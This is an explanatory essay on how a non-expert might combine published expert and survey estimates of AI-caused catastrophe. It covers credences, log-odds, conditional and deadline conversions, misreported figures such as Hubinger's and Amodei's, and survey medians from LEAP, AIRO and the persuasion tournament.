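# How to weigh conflicting expert estimates of AI catastrophe when you cannot judge the arguments

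## Published estimates and the reader who cannot judge the arguments

For some years, people who build, study or criticise artificial intelligence have published personal estimates of the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, informally called p(doom). The estimates differ in the event and date they cover. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The figures range from 0% to 99.99%. Most people who come across them cannot check the reasoning behind them. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied, in other settings, how a non-expert should form one opinion from conflicting expert ones.

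This problem concerned only a small audience until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first long stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not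 yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Two people still employed at Anthropic replied in agreement, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Researchers already knew of figures like Hubinger's, and Axios gives a plausible explanation for why people outside the field reacted so differently. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can express enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but almost nobody else would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane or a drug.

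By 21 September the number had reached household finance, when The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) questioned whether a pension was still worth paying into. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so a reader who met both figures could easily mistake two different forecasts for one. On the same day, IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026) reported the opposite extreme, from the head of the company whose chips much of the industry runs on. The science writer Philip Ball challenges the premise in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else.

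### Nine estimates

Some of the best-known estimates come directly from the people who hold them. Geoffrey Irving worked on AI risk at OpenAI and DeepMind, and was then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for serious risks, gave his estimate in an open letter to his family at Thanksgiving. Faisal (2026) quotes the key sentence in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*.

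Other estimates come to readers through reporters. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave his figure at a summit in October, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* relays it from a recording. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, spoke in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research. Reuters covered the video in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which ran in The Jerusalem Post. Scribner's round-up is the source for Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

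The view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares is the hardest to enter in a table, though it is the one a frightened newcomer is most likely to have met. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, amounts to near-certainty of catastrophe if someone builds superhuman AI, but it contains no percentage or date.

| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
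| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "p(doom)", with no definition | none | in a round-up of 9 September 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | near-certainty, no number | everyone dies, if anyone builds superhuman AI | none | 2025 (book) |
| Geoffrey Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none for the deaths; what people do in the next 2 to 10 years decides the outcome | 3 October 2026 |
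| Nikola Jurkovic | about 50% | humanity destroyed or disempowered, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown | end of 2030 | 26 November 2026 |
| Alex Turner | one in three | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 23 October 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 8 or 9 September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none | in a report of 29 September 2026 |
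| Yann LeCun | no number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)", with no definition | none | in a round-up of 9 September 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | 0% | AI ends the world | none of his own; he was answering warnings about 2030 | in a report of 21 September 2026 |

The missing details in this table matter as much as the spread of the estimates. Only Jurkovic, Turner and Hubinger give both a number and a deadline for a stated event. Hubinger and Nanda give minimums, and someone who says "more than 10%" might believe 11% or 40%. LeCun gives no probability for nuclear war, so readers need one from another source to get a figure from his comparison with it.

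The two estimates of 50% also cover different outcomes. Jurkovic's is for disempowerment, meaning that humans permanently lose control of their future, whether or not they survive. Irving's is only for human extinction. Jurkovic made his figure conditional on the absence of a deliberate slowdown, but two days later Deccan Chronicle left that condition out of its headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

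Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, carries a warning that the estimates should be compared directly only with caution, because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary. The 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives of things going "really, really badly" would be even harder to compare.

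### Credence, odds and log-odds

Each number in the table is a credence, which is how likely a person thinks something is, stated as a probability. A forecaster with a credence of 20% in rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but would bet against it at even stakes. There is no record of how often civilisations survive building superintelligence, so these credences are personal judgments rather than measured frequencies, and several of the speakers say so openly. Turner called his one in three an intuitive judgment, according to EconoTimes, and Irving claims no precision for his 50%.

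The same credence can be written in two other ways, and both turn out to be useful when the time comes to combine people's opinions. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds for a probability of 20% are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so for 20% they are about −1.39. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it.

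| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |

Log-odds are useful here because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose someone learns a fact that is four times as likely to turn up in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, her odds of catastrophe go up fourfold. If she started at 20%, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1, or 50%. If she started at 1%, her odds become 4 to 99, or about 3.9%, and if she started at 95%, they become 76 to 1, or about 98.7%. These are increases of 30, 2.9 and 3.7 percentage points, but each raises her log-odds by the same amount, 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4).

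Log-odds measure how much evidence separates two people, and percentages can badly misrepresent that amount. The gap between 50% and 95% is 45 percentage points and the gap between 1% and 20% is only 19, but the second gap is larger in log-odds, at 3.21 against 2.94.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title, at the top of the table, gives no number, so anyone who wants to do arithmetic with their view has to choose one. Both 95% and 99.99% seem like fair renderings of near-certainty. But 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1, or log-odds of 9.21, and on the log-odds scale it is further from 95% than 50% is from 1%. The choice between the two figures is therefore a large assumption about how much evidence it would take to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds.

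Huang's 0%, at the bottom of the table, is a worse problem. A credence of 0% has odds of zero and log-odds of minus infinity. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no evidence could move a person who literally held it. Huang was presumably speaking loosely, as people do in interviews, and meant "too small to worry about". To use his figure, one has to replace it with a small positive number, which is again somebody's guess.

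### Who the reader is

Twelve days after Coxon's post, Craig Oliver, who writes the newsletter Desperately Seeking Wisdom, described the layperson's predicament well in *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?* (Oliver, 2026). He had heard serious people give a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, and others go as high as one in four. He says he is no expert and asks what choice he has but to believe them.

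Serious people disagree about AI catastrophe, so the reasonable request to believe them doesn't tell a reader which estimate to accept. LeCun, Huang and Yampolskiy are all serious by any test a layperson could apply, but LeCun and Huang disagree with Yampolskiy, and no one can believe all three.

The reader from here on is someone in Oliver's position. She can read numbers, dates and job titles, and she can look up whether a person's past forecasts came true. She can notice that Irving has worked at two leading AI companies and a government institute, that Huang's company profits when people buy more AI, and that Hubinger's employer was weeks away from selling shares to the public when he posted. She can also notice that Turner gave roughly one in three for an AI *takeover*, with no time horizon, in a September essay, and one in three for AI *killing humanity* within ten years in October.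 She can wonder whether he meant the same thing both times. But she cannot tell a good technical argument from a bad one. If one researcher explains why a trained system would come to have dangerous goals and another explains why it would not, each explanation sounds right to her while she is reading it.

She has also met the most pessimistic figure first, and so far it is the only one she has trusted.

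An obvious alternative is to learn enough to judge the arguments oneself. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, has been trying to do this. In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a more recent medallist, left mathematical research for AI safety and asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of an institute he was founding. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and decided it was time to find out. He describes his progress so far in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026).

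Gowers describes the debate as layers of argument. The first layer holds the arguments that occur to anyone within a few minutes, the second holds the standard rejoinders, the third holds the replies to those, and so on. His own main argument used to be that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now places his old case against the risk in the first layer, among the arguments that make people who have thought properly about the subject roll their eyes. He made that case to Yudkowsky in a three-hour recorded conversation in January 2025. The recording was never released, and he suspects the main reason was the weakness of his arguments. He has since read Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found it better than he expected. He writes that he is still far too uncertain to urge any particular position on anybody.

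If that is where one of the world's leading mathematicians stands after an honest attempt, it would be strange to tell the reader that she just needs to study more. Part of the difficulty is time and training, but Gowers has more of both than most people, and he thinks a mathematician's training is well suited to the subject. The layers of argument are a bigger obstacle, because the reader's conclusion depends on when she gets tired and stops. She may be calm after the first layer and alarmed after the second, and she can't know whether a third would change her mind again.

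Gowers compares the layer-one arguments to those of climate deniers, whose mistakes anyone can look up in two seconds. Looking them up works for climate science because the rebuttals were established long ago. But Irving writes that several of the most fundamental debates in AI are unresolved, and he does not expect them to be resolved until it is too late to change course. So the reader cannot just wait for the experts to agree.

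Finishing the course would not settle the question either. Most of the people in the table have been through these arguments many times, and their estimates still range from one end of the scale to the other. A reader who worked through every layer and arrived at, say, 30% would add one more estimate to theirs. She would still have to decide how far to trust it over the conclusions of people who had spent much longer on the arguments.

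Reading the arguments can still be worthwhile. Most people can judge some of them a little, and Gowers wrote his post for readers at about this stage. The reader defined here can't judge them at all, which simplifies the problem. Someone who knows more can reach the same conclusions she does and then adjust them.

She has to form an estimate using only the figures and what she can learn about the people who gave them. She starts out frightened and nearly certain of catastrophe, and would no doubt welcome a rule that lowered her estimate, but that is no reason to adopt one. If a rule is sound, she should be willing to follow it even when it raises her estimate.

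## What each estimate refers to and what it rests on

Before combining any figures, the reader should write down the event each one refers to, the deadline, and any condition the speaker attached, such as "if someone builds superintelligence" or "if nobody slows down". She should take these from the speaker's own words where possible, because people who repeat a figure tend to keep the number and change what it refers to.

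Most people who give estimates mean one of four events. Some mean extinction, and others mean disempowerment, which people might survive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters about long-term risks, asks about a global catastrophe, in which more than 10% of people alive die within a five-year period. Others say only that things might go badly, which could cover almost anything. Benthall (2026) took the title of *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* from a phrase by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and reasonably asks what outcomes could be similarly bad.

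Everyone dying is one way for things to go badly, so a consistent person can't think extinction is more likely than things going badly. Their estimate for things going badly is therefore an upper limit on their estimate for extinction. People who repeat these figures often treat that upper limit as the estimate for extinction itself.

### Figures that changed in the retelling

In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Dario Amodei on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". In the quoted words, he gives no deadline and doesn't mention extinction. The reference to extinction comes from Axios, which defined p(doom) for its readers as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar, in *Anthropic's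 CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, interpreted the same answer as including threats to societal systems and badly misused AI.

A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opened by stating that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The Axios report it linked to does not support attributing either extinction or that time frame to Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had also described his earlier range of 10% to 25% as the chance of humanity's destruction, while Scribner gives that range for "a catastrophic outcome".

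Amodei's two numbers add up to 100%. Taken literally, his 25% for a bad outcome covers every future that isn't really, really good, presumably including many in which people are still alive. His credence in extinction could be 20% or 1%, since the quotation rules out only figures above 25%. The institute cited the 25% to show how wildly forecasts vary, and compared it with its experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Some of the gap between the two figures is disagreement, but some may exist only because things can go badly without everyone dying.

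Hubinger's figure went wrong in a different way. His post, which Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces in full, gives a chance of more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to September 2036. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030, and had attached no percentage. Fortune (2026) printed the two deadlines in consecutive paragraphs, each correctly. Others ran them together:

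- Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, put Hubinger's number beside Coxon's name and date in the headline, although the summary underneath keeps the two men apart.
- Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger exactly and a few lines later restates his figure as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.
- The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the first sentence.

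CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves the deadline out of its headline. Maxwell's opening sentence changes "more than 10%" to 10% and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the post.

These slips can also make a rebuttal of one claim look like a rebuttal of another. Two days after Coxon resigned, the AI critic Gary Marcus published a rebuttal of Coxon's warning, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). A reader who thought Hubinger's 10% was also for 2030 would conclude that Marcus had answered both, but Hubinger could accept Marcus's headline without changing his figure.

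The event an estimate refers to can also change between reports. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is disempowerment rather than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern neural networks, has given an estimate of 10% to 20%. TechSpot reported that range as the chance that AI eventually takes control away from humans, while Axios reported it as the chance of human extinction.

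### Removing a condition

A conditional estimate is a probability that holds only if something else happens. To turn one into a plain probability, the reader needs to know how likely that something is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if built) × P(built) + P(catastrophe if not built) × P(not built)

Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence, and the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds it by 2036. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of extinction. If the reader puts the chance of building it at 20%, the result is 10%, and at 90% it is 45%. The risk from lesser AI if nobody builds superintelligence usually adds little. If that risk is 1%, it adds 0.4 percentage points in the 60% case. The total is slightly too high as a forecast for 2036, because a system finished that December might do its damage later.

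The pessimistic figure the reader started with is conditional on someone building superhuman AI, as the "If" that begins Yudkowsky and Soares's title indicates. Someone who accepts their view completely, reads it as 95%, and gives a 60% chance that anyone builds superhuman AI by 2036 should put the chance of extinction by then at about 57%. A reader who has treated 95% as the chance that everyone dies has left out the chance that no one builds it. If she thinks someone is nearly certain to build it eventually, the correction is small, but she needs separate reasons for that belief.

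Jurkovic's 50% needs the same treatment, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%, and the risk after one at 10%, would get an overall risk of 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Irving's 50% has no such condition and already allows for the possibility that nobody builds smarter-than-human AI. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody does, his estimate of the risk once it is built is 50% / 0.8, or 62.5%.

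Some statements depend on several conditions. In the post that Axios quotes, Christiano wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He gave no numbers, but if we invent a 60% chance of building it, a 50% chance that alignment is still too weak and an 80% chance of then losing control, the chance of disempowerment is 24%. If mass death then has an even chance of following, its probability is 12%. Both figures could fairly represent his opinion, and even the 12% isn't the chance of extinction, since "most people" leaves survivors.

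"If nothing is done" is the hardest condition to pin down. A commenter on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) pointed out that climate forecasters can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell, so there is no clear picture of a world in which they do nothing. The reader can record this condition, but she shouldn't expect to convert the estimate accurately.

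### Moving a deadline

Two estimates with different deadlines can be compared if the risk is the same every year. Call the yearly risk h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, so

P(catastrophe within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years works out to about 1.05% a year, or 4.4% over the roughly 4.3 years from his post to the end of 2030. On that assumption, commentators who gave his 10% as the risk by 2030 more than doubled his minimum for that period. At the yearly rate their version implies, the risk over the full ten years would be 22%.

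| Who | As stated | Yearly risk | By the end of 2030 | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger (minimum) | 10% in ten years | 1.0% | 4.4% | 10% |
| Turner | one in three in ten years | 4.0% | 16% | 33% |
| Jurkovic | 50% by the end of 2030 | 16% | 50% | 82% |

The last figure in the table, 82%, is doubtful because it assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. Jurkovic never gave that figure, and nothing suggests that he believes it. He may well think that the next few years are unusually dangerous and that the worst will be over if humanity gets through them. A constant yearly risk is a reasonable assumption for car accidents, because roads change little from one year to the next. But most of the speakers fear a system that nobody has built yet. The risk from it is close to zero until it exists, jumps when it does, and may fall again if people learn to control it.

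The Forecasting Research Institute's own numbers show this pattern. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, had these medians in September 2026 for a global catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause: 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These imply an average yearly risk of about 0.29% between 2030 and 2050, nearly thirty times the risk in the first year, and about 0.14% between 2050 and 2100. Extrapolating from the 2030 figure at a constant yearly risk would give 2.6% by 2050, less than half the models' forecast. The models' 2030 forecasts were also 1.42 times as high when they assumed faster progress in AI over the next six months, so the yearly risk they forecast depends on how capable AI becomes.

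Compounding a one-year estimate over ten years can overstate the risk even if the true yearly risk never changes. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% every year and that it is zero. Her estimate for the first year is 5%, which would compound to about 40% over ten years. But each safe year is evidence that the risk is zero, so her estimate should fall as safe years pass. The correct ten-year figure is about 33%, half of the 65% that a 10% yearly risk would produce.

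The converted numbers are rough, so it is safer to work with bounds. A credence of 10% within ten years means at most 10% by 2030, however the risk is spread over those years, and a credence of 50% by 2030 means at least 50% within ten years. If a conclusion holds at both ends of the range these bounds allow, the reader doesn't need the formula.

### The objection that the numbers rest on nothing

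These calculations assume the figures are worth converting. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks combining experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. She draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, whose 2024 essay makes this objection most carefully.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. They know of only three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic, and they argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

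Inductive estimates rely on a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Insurers have one for car accidents. Political events are harder to classify, but a forecaster could treat Greece leaving the euro as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us predict whether someone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

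Deductive estimates need a trustworthy theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they know how impact energy relates to frequency and can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and there is no agreed model of either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it to a brain, but even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether anyone could control such an AI.

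Subjective estimates rest on the forecaster's own judgment. A good record justifies trusting that judgment in geopolitics, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to something as different as AI catastrophe. Nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast that came true, either. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters of rare events. One always knows the true probability and reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

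They conclude that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that it can't provide one if the estimate behind the restriction rests only on somebody's intuition.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not softened their position since. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". They also called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might settle the matter. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disputes that category in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against far-reaching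 state intervention, this time without relying on the case against probabilities, but they still list the 2024 essay among their foundational pieces.

The economist and columnist Tim Harford has a similar doubt for a different reason. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he reports that Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford agrees with the second remark. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. That method works poorly for a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true.

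Harford also asks what such forecasts are for. Planners at a mainframe computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power without asking whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops, so even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been useless to them. He suspects that people often share p(doom) figures to make small talk or get attention. But he sees some merit in the institute's dashboard because it also covers smaller disasters, which we can observe and which may tell us something about larger ones.

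### How much of the objection applies to a private reader

The objection is a good reason to distrust precise estimates. Nobody should care whether an expert says 10% or 12%, and a law that depended on the difference would be indefensible. The objection is strongest against Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the most precise figure in circulation. Even starting from 95%, reaching 99.99% takes a great deal of evidence, and it is hard to see where that evidence could have come from if there is neither a reference class nor a theory.

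The thought experiment about scoring shows that track records can't separate someone who says 1% from someone who says one in a million. This matters less here because the reader's experts mostly disagree about 1%, 10%, 50% and 95%. A forecaster who gave 50% to each of ten independent events that really had a 1% chance would expect about five to happen and would usually see none. Rarity is therefore a much smaller problem for these estimates, though the problem of finding comparable events remains.

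Some researchers try to show how they reach their estimates. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, sorts the ways humanity might survive powerful AI and uses them to produce rough estimates of p(doom). To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humanity has four chances to survive, and each fails half the time once the earlier ones have failed. The probability of doom is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. If each fails 80% of the time, it is 41%. The result still depends heavily on guesses, but critics can see each guess and dispute the ones they think are wrong.

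Narayanan and Kapoor question only the use of forecasts in public policy, and write that forecasts may be helpful to private decision makers. They don't say that the reader can ignore the figures. If she did, and acted as though the risk were zero, she would be acting on Huang's number, which has no reference class behind it either. The alien example works because we already have good reasons to think a landing unlikely. It would be less persuasive if several of the world's richest companies were openly trying to bring the aliens here.

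The reader also can't accept the objection and keep the highest estimate, because if it discredits LeCun's intuition, it discredits Yudkowsky's too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates are probably inflated, partly because people who think AI is world-changing are more likely to work on it. But they deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others. The reader isn't restricting anyone, so she has to allow for errors in both directions.

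### Holding a range

When the evidence is weak, she does better to hold a range of credences that she can't rule out than a single number. Hinton's two remarks are consistent if he means roughly that 10% is inside the range and nobody knows enough to narrow it to one number. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, when an interviewer asked him for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent", which is honest but useless as a range.

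Two forecasters with identical uncertainty can also publish very different estimates, depending on how they reduce that uncertainty to a single number. A forecaster who finds 0.1%, 1% and 40% equally plausible could report the mean, about 14%, or the median, 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that standard scoring rules reward reporting the mean, although the median may be closer to what we ordinarily call a person's belief.

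To use a range, the reader finds the probability at which she would change her mind about a particular decision. Suppose that money in her pension would be worth twice as much to her at retirement as the same money spent today. She should then keep paying in unless she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that AI makes the pension worthless before she can draw it. If her range runs from 2% to 40%, she should keep paying in wherever in that range the truth lies. Other decisions have much lower thresholds. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. On that view, she should support the research as well as keep paying into her pension.

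A range can't settle a decision when the threshold for acting falls inside it. New evidence may not narrow the range. A fact that multiplies the odds by four moves a range of 1% to 50% up to about 4% to 80%, which is just as wide in log-odds and wider in percentage points. The reader also has to choose where the range begins and ends. If she includes every figure that a serious person has stated, it runs from 0% to 99.99% and rules out almost nothing. To narrow it, she needs some idea of how common each view is among people who know the field, and she can't get that from the nine estimates she happened to see in the news.

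## What surveys of experts and forecasters report

The reader saw the nine estimates because somebody thought them worth printing. A survey also includes people nobody would think to quote, and the simplest rule is to adopt its median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The reader doesn't have to judge anyone's arguments or decide whose answer counts more, and one extreme answer can hardly change the result.

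She still has to choose a survey, and the choice matters because the results differ widely. In 2026 the median probability given for a worldwide disaster by 2100 was 5% among a panel of experts, 12.3% among a set of AI models and 25% among a gathering of AI safety leaders.

### Three medians from 2026

The 5% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, whose members regularly answer new sets of questions. For the ninth set, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes, they replied between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global catastrophe, which has to kill more than 10% of people to count. They also gave estimates on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, and on the assumption that it would be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

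| Assumption about progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute reports that risk is roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high, from a tiny base. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

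LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered an earlier set of questions: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half were therefore economists or policy researchers, not AI engineers. This is defensible because a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and markets respond. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is longer than most people spend on a questionnaire but much less than a serious risk analysis would take.

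The 12.3% is the median forecast for 2100 of the AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard discussed earlier. Every week, each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale. Their median for 2050 is 6%, and both medians are two to three times the human experts' figures for a very similar question. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of four numbers is the midpoint of the middle two, the second-lowest forecast must have been at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's.

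All four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic and may well have drawn on the same human forecasts online, so the reader shouldn't count their answers as four independent forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. Questions about a catastrophe in 2100 are certainly among those other kinds.

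The 25% comes from people who work on preventing such disasters. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The mean was 34%, well above the median, because nine people answered 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

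The summit's question didn't mention AI, so its median covers every cause. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future without humans as they exist today as disempowerment, provided that human preferences still had a major influence on it.

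This makes the 25% hard to compare with the experts' 5%. An AI-designed epidemic that killed 15% of people and then ended would count as a catastrophe under LEAP's definition but not the summit's. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would count only under the summit's. Some of the gap between the two medians must come from who was surveyed, but these surveys can't show how much.

### The same question put to different people

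Two groups answered the same questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) Results* lists 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or engineered diseases. Many others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and global catastrophe.

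The median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, an eightfold difference on an identically worded question. The groups were proportionally closer on catastrophes from any cause, for which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, it gives medians of 6% and 1%.

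The medians also don't show how much people in the tournament disagreed. Even without seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.1%, between five and six times their median for extinction. If the same ratio held for LEAP's experts in 2026, their 5% for a catastrophe would imply about 0.9% for extinction. Converting estimates with a ratio of medians is crude, but it is better than reading the 5% as the chance that everyone dies.

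In LEAP's ninth survey, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median probability was 70%, the experts' was 62%, and the general public's was 35%. For the larger catastrophe, the institute's summary discusses only the experts' medians. If the superforecasters still think as they did in 2022, they think AI will probably do serious damage and doubt mainly that the damage could reach nearly everyone.

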